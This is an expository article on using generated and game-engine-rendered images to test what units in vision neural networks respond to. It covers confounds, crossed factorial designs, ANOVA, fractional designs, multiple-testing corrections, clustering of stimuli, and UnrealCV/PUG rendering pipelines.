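# Testing what vision networks respond to with generated and rendered images

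## Why researchers make images to test a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes something from it, such as the name of the object in the picture. It learns to do this through training on labelled pictures, which adjusts millions of numerical weights, and it is hard to tell from the finished weights what any one part of the network responds to. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this problem, often start by running many photographs through the network, finding the ones that activate a given part most strongly, and naming whatever those photographs share. But a photograph usually shows several things together, which makes it hard to tell which of them the part responds to. Some researchers therefore make their own images with a text-to-image model (a program that turns a written description into a picture) or a video-game engine,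 so that they can choose what appears.

### Units, activations and concepts

CaffeNet, a minor variant of the AlexNet classifier, is small enough to serve as an example. It has eight layers and was trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes such as "candle" and "lawn mower". Its last layer has one output for each class. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides a set of small filters across its input and records how well each filter matches at each position. The fifth layer has 256 filters, and each produces a 13-by-13 map of numbers called a channel. Averaging a channel's 169 numbers gives one number for the whole image.

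A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per image, called its activation for that image. The "lawn mower" output is a unit, and so is a fifth-layer channel after averaging. Papers use the terms differently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, whereas *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes a neuron at one position in the map from the whole channel. The same article shows a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and suggests that single neurons may be the wrong thing to name. A unit can therefore also be a weighted combination of many neurons.

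A concept is a visual property that people can name, such as stripes, snow or a bow tie. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) listed 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, and used photographs with these labels to look for matching units. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) instead define a concept as a family of input patterns that share a common effect on a neuron. These families need not match the properties people can name, and much of the trouble in this field comes from mismatches between the two.

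### What the strongest photographs leave open

If a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, that photograph alone can't show whether the unit is responding to the mower or the grass. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. More photographs are of limited help, because people mostly photograph lawn mowers on lawns. The grass is a confound, a property that varies with the concept being tested and could explain the response instead.

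In a similar case, Bau and colleagues' automatic method labelled one unit in a scene classifier "crosswalk", while a person who had looked at the same unit wrote "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the evidence, but we would expect the unit to respond to a window blind only if the second is right, so a picture of a blind would be more useful than another hundred street scenes. Bau and colleagues also concede that the method is only as good as its collection of labelled images, since a unit that matches a concept missing from the list will score badly.

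Researchers commonly study the nine photographs that activate a unit most, but Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey that all nine may show just one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to. These photographs also don't reveal concepts that lower the activation. Hesse and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose "Irish setter" output rises partly because the snouts of other breeds are absent. Those snouts suppress the output, so the photographs that raise it most tend not to contain any.

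Photographs do have one advantage, which is that they can reveal responses researchers didn't expect. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that at first looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, but a photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur also activated it. An experimenter who made images only of dogs would have missed this.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy in 2016 was activation maximisation, a search for an image that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible. They argue that if an image found this way for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, one can be more confident that grass matters to that output. This seems only partly right, because they searched among images from a generator trained on ImageNet, which may add grass simply because it often appeared with lawn mowers in the training images. *Feature Visualization* raises the same doubt about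 learned generators in general. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that optimised images explained little more than strongly activating photographs did.

### Finding a property and setting it

Comparing photographs can make a unit seem to detect an object that has no effect on it. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 whenever grass is in view and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether there is a lawn mower. If 90% of the photographs with a mower contain grass, compared with 20% of the rest, the average activation is 9 for photographs with mowers and 2 for photographs without. The unit looks like a lawn-mower detector, but adding a mower to any one picture without disturbing the rest would not change its activation.

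Comparing photographs as one finds them is observation. Changing one property of the input and measuring what happens to the activation is intervention. Hesse and colleagues write the second idea down formally. Let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, let x stand for everything else in the image, and let f be the activation. The effect of the concept is then

f(x, C = 1) − f(x, C = 0).

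A positive difference means that the concept excites the unit in that image, and a negative one means that the unit encodes the concept's absence. The rest of the image, x, has to be the same with and without the concept. The result holds only for that x. Adding a mower might not change the unit's response on a lawn but change it a lot in a car park, and only testing a range of settings would reveal this.

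*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) classes making images as a constructive intervention, in contrast to destructive ones such as switching off a neuron. Its test generates pictures of the concept a unit is thought to respond to and measures how many of them strongly activate the unit. This is a fair test of whether the unit responds to such pictures, but it is weaker evidence of why. A text-to-image model prompted with "a lawn mower" will probably draw a lawn as well, and the unit may be responding to the lawn. Generating images protects against a confound like this only if the experimenter also controls whether it appears.

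Brain research suggests that this problem is common. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) studied 260 concepts in *From Activation to Specificity*. They generated pictures of each concept, used an editing model to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the picture, and generated pictures of related things (such as a beach or a wave for "person surfing"). They then used a model of the human visual brain to predict the response to every picture. Over 70% of the brain regions that would have been assigned to a concept based on strong activation alone failed to respond specifically to it. The test was strict. A picture had to excite the region more than any of its edits did, and the comparison with related things used the ten pictures that excited the region most. A less strict test would probably have failed fewer regions, but would be unlikely to have eliminated the problem.

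### How a diffusion model and a game engine make an image

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. In training, a program takes a picture, mixes random noise ε into it at a random strength t, and has a network estimate the noise from the spoiled result xₜ. Training makes the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² as small as possible on average, where ε̂ is the network's estimate. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, use 40 steps and a popular variant called flow matching, in which the network outputs a velocity v and each step is

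x ← x + Δt · v(x, t, c).

Here t runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture), so Δt is negative, and c is the encoded prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes the process as refining coarse structures into fine details. Since the early 2020s, the network has changed from a convolutional design called a U-Net to the diffusion transformer (Feng et al., 2026, *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*), but the outline of the procedure has stayed the same.

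*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that feeds a text prompt into the network through a mechanism called cross-attention. An encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention gives each part of the half-finished image a weighted mix of them. To save computation, the network works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) added a way to strengthen the prompt's influence by combining the estimates the network makes with and without the prompt. Stronger guidance gives better-looking but less varied images. Because the prompt acts at every step, including the early ones that fix the layout, an experimenter who changes one word can also change the layout, even when the starting noise is the same.

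A game engine makes an image from a description of a scene, which specifies the surfaces of objects in three dimensions, how their materials reflect light, the lights, and the camera's position and direction. For every pixel, the engine calculates which surface is in view and how much light of each colour it sends towards the camera. *UnrealCV* (Qiu and Yuille, 2016) introduced a plug-in for the Unreal Engine that lets an outside program change these settings by command. Qiu and Yuille used it to test an object-detection network on images of a virtual living room, with the camera always pointed at the sofa. From one side of the room, raising the camera from 30 to 60 degrees cut the network's average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) from 1.0 to 0.1. People found the sofa easily from every angle. Only the camera moved, so its position made the difference, though moving it also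 changed what was behind the sofa in the image.

Images from such an engine, called rendered images, are useful because of this exactness. *PUG* (2023), a family of image sets also built with the Unreal Engine, gives the example of a network that recognises an elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum. Both images use the same 3D model of the animal, whereas photographs would show two different elephants. The background must therefore cause the error, provided that the elephant is lit the same way in both scenes. The drawback is that somebody has to build the 3D models. The *PUG* team bought some of its 3D assets and took others from an online library, and Qiu and Yuille list the limited variety of such content among the unsolved problems.

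Generated images, the output of a learned model such as a diffusion model, have the opposite strengths. A prompt for a bow tie on a snowman takes no more effort to write than one for a chair, but prompts give only loose control over the image. *PUG* notes that it is not uncommon for generative models to ignore parts of a prompt. This remains a problem. Golbari and colleagues' 2026 pipeline used a second model to check every set of about a hundred images meant to lack a concept, and kept about 80 to 100 from each set. With both generated and rendered images, a network may also treat a synthetic image differently from a photograph of the same thing, a risk known as the domain gap.

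### The older dispute over artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists were debating the use of artificial and natural images long before these tools existed. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. Bars and striped gratings were the standard stimuli for decades afterwards. In its December 2005 issue, *Nature Neuroscience* published arguments for and against using them.

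Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to understand how the brain handles what it meets in the world. Most notions of sensory processing at the time, they noted, came from simple sets of stimuli that may not be enough. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, provided some evidence for this view by comparing how sensitive cells were to the same visual features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in a feature's position, were markedly more sensitive in natural images, but simple cells were not. The effect came from the way the component waves of a natural image line up (their phase), so an experiment with random patterns alone would have missed it.

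Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, replied that natural images are too poorly understood for controlled experiments. A cell that fires when some part of a natural image is present may be responding to that part or to something else that tends to appear with it, and these correlations make it hard to tell which. This is the same problem as the lawn mower on grass, described eleven years earlier. They also pointed out that researchers had found every known extension of the standard model of the primary visual cortex with synthetic stimuli, and none with natural ones. They thought natural images should be used to test a finished model, except when studying cells in higher visual areas whose workings nobody yet knows, where natural images may be the only way to begin.

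The two camps did agree on a standard. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which Dan and Rust both co-wrote, held that a model should predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. The argument about method continued. At a later Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, the organisers complained that the vast majority of experiments still used very artificial stimuli, and Movshon again argued for artifice.

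For the deeper layers of a vision network, Rust and Movshon's exception seems to apply better than their rule, since a grating can't test whether a unit responds to bow ties. Photographs are a sensible source of hypotheses, which researchers can then test with images they make. Rendered images suit Rust and Movshon's programme best because the experimenter knows every setting. Generated images suit it less well because they come from models that learned from large collections of pictures, and they may carry over the same correlations.

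Neuroscientists have started using generated images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) turns a verbal hypothesis about what excites a monkey's visual neuron into prompts, generates pictures from them, and compares the neuron's predicted responses to those pictures with its predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. If the hypothesis is right, the pictures should rank near the top. The procedure also shifts, rotates and rescales each picture and keeps the version with the highest predicted response. Because this step could raise the response by itself, the researchers did the same to randomly chosen photographs for comparison.

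## Designing the comparison before making any images

A unit that seems to detect wolves might instead be responding to snow, grey fur or pointed ears. It helps to list these explanations before making any images, because an image can only distinguish between two explanations if they predict different activations for it.

### From a claim to a set of factors

Each rival explanation becomes a factor with two or more settings, called levels. The ground might be snow or grass, and the animal might be a wolf or a dog. A dog is a better comparison than a teacup because it shares more of the wolf's properties. If a unit responds more to wolves than to teacups, it could be detecting wolves, fur or anything with legs. Pointed ears are harder to control for, because they are part of what makes a wolf look like a wolf, but a husky has them too.

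The next step is to cross the factors, which means making the same number of pictures for every combination of levels. Wolves then appear on snow exactly as often as dogs do, which is rarely true of photographs.

The experimenter has to hold everything except the animal constant or vary it at random. Fixing the viewpoint makes the activations scatter less than random viewpoints do, but the result then applies only to that viewpoint. Randomizing the viewpoint extends the result to a wider range of pictures, and chance will roughly balance the viewpoints between wolves and dogs. The viewpoint should not depend on the animal, as it would if the experimenter rendered every wolf from the front because the 3D model looks bad from behind.

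### Wolves and dogs on snow and grass

Suppose that a crossed experiment gives these mean activations. The numbers are invented.

| | Snow | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 8 | 3 |
| Dog | 7 | 2 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in activation when that factor changes and the others don't. Going from grass to snow adds 5 for wolves and 5 for dogs, so the main effect of snow is 5. Going from dog to wolf adds 1 on either ground, so the main effect of the animal is 1, and the unit responds mostly to snow.

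As with the lawn mower and the grass, photographs would give a very different impression. If 90% of wolf photographs show snow and the rest show grass, their average activation is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. If only 10% of dog photographs show snow, theirs is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5. The difference of 5.0 is made up as follows:

wolf–dog difference = effect of animal + (0.9 − 0.1) × effect of snow = 1 + 0.8 × 5.

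So four-fifths of the apparent preference for wolves comes from the snow.

In this example, snow adds the same amount for both animals. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A second unit might have an activation of 8 for wolves on snow and 2 for the other three combinations. For this unit, snow adds 6 for wolves and nothing for dogs. The interaction is the difference between these effects, (8 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 6, though some textbooks halve it. Both main effects are 3, even though changing only the animal or only the background changes the activation by either 6 or 0.

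This second unit also shows the risk of changing one factor at a time from a single starting picture. If an experimenter starts with a dog on grass, replacing the grass with snow doesn't change the unit's response, and neither does replacing the dog with a wolf. The experimenter would have to test the fourth combination, a wolf on snow, to find out what the unit responds to.

### Telling an effect from scatter

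Pictures of the same combination will differ in pose, lighting and so on, and their activations will differ too. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares the effect of each factor with this scatter. For two factors it describes the activation of picture k, with animal i on ground j, as

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + εₖ,

where μ is the overall mean, α and β are the effects of the animal and the ground, αβ is their interaction and ε is everything else. The test statistic for a factor is

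F = mean square between levels / mean square within groups.

A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. If the factor has no effect, F should be around 1. The p-value is the probability of an F at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect.

For a two-level factor with effect d and N pictures in total, the numerator of F is N × d² / 4. Ten pictures of each combination in the first wolf example give N = 40. If the variance within each combination is 4, snow has F = 250 / 4 = 62.5 and the animal has F = 10 / 4 = 2.5. The animal's p-value is about 0.12, which most researchers would call not significant. With 40 pictures of each combination, the animal's F rises to 10 and its p-value falls to about 0.002, even though the effect is still 1. A report should give both F and the effect size, because F shows how clearly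 an effect stands out from the scatter but doesn't measure how large it is.

F also depends on what counts as scatter. If the analysis leaves out the ground, the differences between snow and grass become part of the scatter, and the animal's F in the 40-picture experiment drops from 2.5 to just under 1. In a game engine, the experimenter also controls the amount of scatter. If every render of a wolf on snow used the same settings, the renders would be identical, the scatter would be zero, and F would be infinite for any effect, however small.

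An interaction between factors has its own F statistic. *AgroDesign* (2026), a software framework for farm trials, gives an example with three nitrogen levels and two plant spacings. F was 433.5 for nitrogen, 112.5 for spacing, and only 1.5 for their interaction (p = 0.262), so the software interprets each main effect separately. That seems right, mostly because the response curves were nearly parallel. The p-value alone would be weaker support, since an experiment with 18 measurements can easily miss an interaction.

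If 20 factors have no effect and each is tested at a threshold of 0.05, one will look significant on average. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 / (k − i + 1), stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For five factors, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, which suits a search through thousands of units better. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison made, including those a user might not have reported. It makes sense to do the same for every factor or unit tested.

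### Testing many factors with fewer combinations

Five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A fractional factorial design uses only some of them, chosen so that each factor still appears equally often at both levels. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. A common eight-run plan crosses three factors, A, B and C, and derives the other two from them. With levels coded as +1 and −1, it sets D = AB and E = AC. Applied to wolves, it could look like this:

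| Run | A: ground | B: animal | C: view | D = AB: light | E = AC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snow (+) | wolf (+) | front (+) | bright (+) | near (+) |
| 2 | snow (+) | wolf (+) | side (−) | bright (+) | far (−) |
| 3 | snow (+) | dog (−) | front (+) | dim (−) | near (+) |
| 4 | snow (+) | dog (−) | side (−) | dim (−) | far (−) |
| 5 | grass (−) | wolf (+) | front (+) | dim (−) | far (−) |
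| 6 | grass (−) | wolf (+) | side (−) | dim (−) | near (+) |
| 7 | grass (−) | dog (−) | front (+) | bright (+) | far (−) |
| 8 | grass (−) | dog (−) | side (−) | bright (+) | near (+) |

Suppose the wolf has a dark coat, the dog has a pale one, and the unit responds to any mid-grey animal, whatever the ground. A dark wolf in bright light and a pale dog in dim light both look mid-grey. These combinations occur in runs 1 to 4, which are also the only runs with snow, so the unit will look like a perfect snow detector.

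*Process Improvement*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, explains how to find such overlaps with a little algebra. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of ones, written I, so D = AB implies I = ABD, and E = AC implies I = ACE. Multiplying both by A gives A = BD = CE. The estimate for the ground is therefore the sum of the ground effect, the interaction of animal with light and the interaction of view with distance. The other four main effects also overlap with interactions. A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest "word" equal to I. Here that is three, making this a resolution III design, in which main effects overlap with two-factor interactions.

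Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, recommends this eight-run plan for testing vision models. The paper mistakenly labels it resolution IV and states that it leaves main effects unconfounded; NIST's catalogue lists five factors in eight runs as resolution III. With 16 runs, one can cross four factors and set the fifth as E = ABCD. The alias list in *Fractional factorial designs* shows that each main effect then overlaps only with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction only with a three-factor one. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a medical trial protocol, adopts a 16-condition plan of this kind because its theory predicts no sizeable three- or four-way interactions.

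An eight-run plan assumes that two-factor interactions are small compared with main effects, a case of what NIST calls sparsity of effects. This assumption seems doubtful for units in deep layers, which combine many features in non-linear ways. There is also less need to limit the number of runs than in a factory, since making 32 pictures instead of eight takes little extra work. Fractional plans become more useful with ten factors (1,024 combinations), or when a person has to build or check each picture.

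### Three experiments with planted faults

Sarkar's mistake doesn't affect the paper's results, because the experiments didn't use the eight-run plan. They used larger sets of images with balanced factor levels, 5,000 in the first experiment and 400 in the second. Sarkar built known faults into two networks and an image generator to see whether ANOVA would find them. For each image, Sarkar measured the task loss, which is high when the network's answer is wrong, rather than the activation of any unit.

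The first experiment used dSprites, a set of simple images showing a square, an ellipse or a heart at 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. A small network learned to name the shapes from 30,000 training images, which had two faults. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could name a shape from its position alone. The images also covered only 5 of the 40 orientations. The network scored 100% on the training images but 49.9% on balanced ones, where guessing would give 33%.

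The audit gave F values of 219.7 for shape, 45.9 for orientation, 5.8 for size, 2.1 for horizontal position and 1.5 for vertical position. After Holm's correction, all five were significant, including size and vertical position, where Sarkar had planted nothing. With 5,000 images, significance alone is little help in identifying which factors matter.

Horizontal position had a low F even though it predicted the shape perfectly in training, probably because Sarkar analysed one factor at a time. A network that relied entirely on position would classify everything on the left as a square. In the balanced images, it would be correct for about a third of the shapes at each position, so its average loss would barely change with position. The shortcut would appear in the interaction between shape and position, which a one-factor analysis leaves out. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with many interactions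 may need a multi-factor analysis.

Sarkar then trained the network further on 3,000 images chosen to repair the two faults, which raised accuracy to 79.0%. Training on the same number of images drawn at random from the balanced set gave 82.4%, and another random-sampling baseline reached 85.1%. Sarkar treats these baselines as reference points because they draw on the full range of balanced images. Still, the experiment supports using ANOVA to diagnose faults more than to choose training images.

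In the second experiment, a network had to label every pixel in scenes containing three objects. Six factors described each scene, but only the objects' material varied across the 500 training scenes. In the audit, background complexity had by far the largest F, at 89.8, followed by light intensity at 10.3, occlusion (objects hiding one another) at 5.9 and light direction at 5.8. Camera angle, at 2.2, and material, at 1.5, were not significant. The low value for material makes sense, since it was the only factor that varied in training. The audit's 400 images could not cover all 972 combinations of the six factors, so it provides little evidence about interactions.

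Sarkar repaired this network with extra scenes and a penalty for responding differently to pairs of scenes that differed only in a problem factor. The mean overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The F for background complexity fell to 9.8, but the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network had shifted its reliance from one factor to another. This may be right, but F divides the variation between camera angles by the remaining scatter. When a network makes almost no errors, that scatter could be so small that even a tiny effect of camera angle produces a huge F. The average loss at each angle would show how large the effect is.

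The third experiment tested whether ANOVA can detect a faulty image generator. The generator drew coloured shapes with five supposedly independent settings, but the "rough" style also made shapes 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. Sarkar compared the results with those from a version without the fault.

| Factor | F, perfect generator | F, faulty generator |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
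| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The F for style rose by 4.7, which Sarkar counts as detecting the leak. But the F for shape fell by 4.1, almost as much, although the fault didn't involve shape, and the table doesn't include the variation between runs. More importantly, the test needs a perfect generator for comparison. An experimenter with only the faulty one would see an F of 7.1 for style and conclude that the network is sensitive to style. Nobody has a perfect version of a diffusion model, and Sarkar leaves tests on diffusion models to future work.

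Measuring the pictures is more practical because it requires neither a second generator nor a network to test. In Sarkar's third experiment, it would have shown that the rough shapes were too large. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) reports such a check on portraits of members of the US Congress, which an image model had edited to change whether the person had a moustache. The edited portraits also differed systematically in other features, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of the moustache.

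### Applying the analysis to units

The same ANOVA can test a unit if the unit's activation replaces the loss. Measuring activation doesn't require a correct answer, and it shows whether a factor raises or lowers the activation. In the dSprites experiment, the output for "square" would probably have been high on the left and low elsewhere, giving horizontal position a large main effect that the loss concealed. But a unit can respond strongly to a factor without affecting the network's answer, so a result about activations doesn't show that the network relies on that factor.

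Researchers studying number have long used ANOVA to identify units that respond to it. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, showed an object-recognition network 600 images of zero to four dots. They crossed the number of dots with three drawing styles, one of which kept total dot area, density and brightness constant. They counted a unit as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but style and the interaction did not. Of 37,632 units, 3,939 (10.5%) passed. If no unit responded to number, about 376 would pass by chance, so multiple testing explains only a small part of the total. But 6,364 units passed before the network was trained, so passing the test is not evidence that a unit has learned anything about number.

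Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had already criticised a study by Nasr and colleagues that used the same method. That study tested 16 numbers in three styles, with seven images per combination, and 9.6% of units passed. When Zhang and Wu used 20 images per combination, about 2% passed, and with 80, none did. They concluded that the original finding came from using too few images.

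The selection rule may explain much of the decline. It requires style to have no significant effect, and with enough images even a very small effect becomes significant. A unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to style would pass with seven images and fail with 80. If so, Zhang and Wu showed that no unit in that network responds to number alone, which is a weaker conclusion than theirs. When they trained a network specifically to count dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination, so large samples don't rule out every unit.

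Defining a wolf detector as a unit with a significant effect of animal and no significant effect of ground has the same problem. It would be better to decide in advance how large the ground effect can be, such as a tenth of the animal effect, and check whether the data are precise enough to show that the ground effect is below that limit.

Counts of selective units can also miss changes in a layer as a whole. Cho, Lee and colleagues found such units in both an untrained AlexNet (7.7%) and a trained one (5.7%) in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026). They also used each network's fifth convolutional layer to judge which of two arrays had the larger proportion of white dots, when the other array had more white dots in total. The untrained network scored 49.9%, which is about chance, and the trained one scored 60.6%.

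### How many images, and how many different wolves

All these calculations assume that each image provides independent evidence, but a thousand renders of one 3D wolf do not, because they share its proportions, its fur texture and any mistakes the artist made. If an experiment uses one wolf model and one dog model, no number of renders can separate the effect of the animal from the other differences between those two models. Images from a single prompt have a similar problem. Changing the seed, the number that fixes a diffusion model's starting noise, gives a new picture, but the images still share the prompt's wording and the diffusion model's typical way of depicting it.

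Statisticians call such groups clusters, and treating their members as independent is pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, explain how it affects conclusions. A brain region's response to "chair", "house" and "tree" can be generalised to other nouns only if the analysis allows for differences between words. When they reanalysed brain-imaging data this way, they found the standard method had inflated test statistics by 50–200% in most of the datasets.

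Snow is easier to test than the animal, because the same wolf model can stand on both snow and grass. Each such pair of images gives one difference in activation. With N models and m pairs per model, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = √(τ² / N + σ² / (mN)),

where τ² is the variance of the snow effect between models and σ² is the variance of the differences within a model. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, give a formula of this form for experiments on animals and cells. More pairs per model shrink only the second term.

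Suppose, again with invented numbers, that τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. A thousand pairs from one wolf model give a standard error of 1.0. Treating those pairs as independent would give 0.06, about one-sixteenth of the true standard error. A thousand pairs spread over ten models give 0.32. Fifty models with one pair each give a slightly smaller standard error than that, with only 50 pairs in total.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 at the 0.05 level, you need roughly 7.8 × (τ² + σ²/m) models. With the same numbers as before, that is 40 models with one pair each, 15 with five pairs or 9 with a hundred. For generated images, N is the number of different prompts and m the number of seeds per prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes a similar calculation for language models that answer each question several times, and finds that repeats stop helping once σ²/m is well below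 τ². Here, going from one seed to five helps a lot, but going from 20 to 100 hardly matters.

In simulations by Aarts and colleagues, where the true average effect was zero but varied between clusters, tests that ignored clusters found a significant effect up to about 50% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend at least 10 clusters with five observations per condition in each, and at least 30 clusters to also estimate how much the effect varies. Miller corrects the standard error by adding up the correlations within each cluster. On one reading test for language models, this correction tripled the standard error.

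Such corrections work best with many clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals, with or without a correction for clusters, for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For an experiment with ten or twenty wolf models, a simpler option is to average the differences within each model and run an ordinary t-test on those averages. In the simulations by Aarts and colleagues, the equivalent test kept false positives at the intended rate but was somewhat less likely to detect a real effect with only ten clusters.

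## Rendering test images with a game engine

A crossed experiment can need thousands of images, too many to set up by hand, so researchers write a program that changes one setting of a game engine, saves the picture and moves on to the next combination.

### How a program controls the engine

UnrealCV, the plugin from Qiu and Yuille, runs a server inside the game that can read and change the scene. A client library lets a Python or MATLAB script send the server commands as plain text. Commands that begin with "vget" read from the scene, and those that begin with "vset" change it. For example, "vset /camera/0/position 0 0 0" moves the first camera to the origin, and "vget /camera/0/image" saves the view from it. The server can also save the distance to the surface shown in each pixel, and a mask that marks which object each pixel belongs to.

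The *PUG* team at Meta replaced single commands with a description of the whole scene. They imported 3D objects and backgrounds into the Unreal editor and compiled each environment into a standalone Linux program. A Python library called TorchMultiverse sends the program a scene description in JSON, which might specify the scene "Snow", the animal "Wolf", a scale of 1.0, a camera angle of 45 degrees and the texture "Default". The program then freezes the scene and returns a picture. Each image took about a second on one graphics processor, and with 64 processors the team rendered about 200,000 images in an hour.

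In *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, Gutbier (2025) reports that the Python code Meta released was incomplete and the Unreal side was missing. Gutbier therefore wrote an open-source plugin that runs entirely inside the engine. The user enters lists of scenes, objects, materials, light colours, camera directions and fog settings, and the plugin renders every combination. It takes about 0.06 seconds per image, partly because it copies the finished frame instead of calling a screenshot function that renders the scene again.

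### From 3D models to a table of activations

The first step is finding 3D models, which game developers call assets. Gutbier used only free ones and found just three classes with five usable models each, so the final set has four models in each of seven classes, such as hammers, umbrellas and desks. Gutbier also dropped some objects, such as oranges, because they became unrecognisable when their material or lighting changed.

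The 3D models then have to match the network's classes. A 3D library might have one category for chairs, whereas ImageNet has separate classes for folding chairs and barber chairs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) took three models from each of the 55 categories in the ShapeNet library, listed the ImageNet classes that belong to each category, and scored every answer by both exact class and category. For clocks, the networks averaged 28.1% for the exact class and 67.1% for the category, so more than half of their wrong answers named another kind of clock. The same problem can affect a test of one output unit, because the "wall clock" output may stay low if the 3D model looks more like an alarm clock.

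Next, the program places the object in the scene and aims the camera at it. Gutbier's plugin fits an imaginary sphere of radius r around the object and puts the camera at a distance of

d = 1.05 × r / tan(θ / 4),

where θ is the camera's field of view. For a 90-degree field of view, d is about 2.5r. The object then takes up no more than about half the width of the frame from any direction, and a hammer and a desk come out at similar sizes.

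It is worth checking that the 3D models are recognisable before rendering the full set. Gutbier rendered all 28 from the front in eight scenes, with their original materials, white light and no fog. ConvNeXt-Large, the most accurate of the eight networks tested, named 70.5% of these 224 images correctly, but only 37.5% of the full set, so most of its errors on the full set must come from the added changes. ResNet-50, an older network, named only 36.6% of the plain images correctly. In a test of a single unit, a person should judge whether the models are recognisable, because dropping those that fail to activate the unit would bias the result towards the hypothesis.

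The program also has to wait after each change, because Unreal Engine 5 calculates the light that bounces between surfaces over several frames. A picture taken just after a switch from red to blue light may still have a red tint. Gutbier's plugin waits 0.05 seconds, a delay tuned by hand to the slowest scene. One can test whether this is long enough by rendering the same settings in two different orders and comparing the pictures. Gutbier also turned off auto exposure, which brightens dark scenes and would partly cancel any change in light intensity.

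A table lists the exact settings for each image, one row per image. For PUG: Animals, one of Meta's image sets, the columns are the filename, scene, animal, scale, camera angle and texture. Leinberger's version of the plugin also saves a black-and-white mask of the object with each image.

Finally, the experimenter runs the images through the network and adds the activations to the table. In most software, this takes a short piece of code called a hook, which copies a layer's output as it is computed. For a convolutional channel, it makes sense to save both the maximum and the average over positions. Many networks also set negative values to zero. Saving the value from just before that step shows whether a unit that outputs zero was close to responding.

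### What tests with the PUG images found

Meta released four sets of images.

| Set | Images | Contents | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG: Animals | 215,040 | 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures, 4 camera angles | every combination |
| PUG: ImageNet | 88,328 | 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes | one factor changed at a time |
| PUG: SPAR | 43,560 | scenes with up to two of 32 animals, 10 backgrounds | nearly every combination |
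| PUG: AR4T | 249,986 for training, 23,216 for testing | objects with captions about their positions and attributes | random sample |

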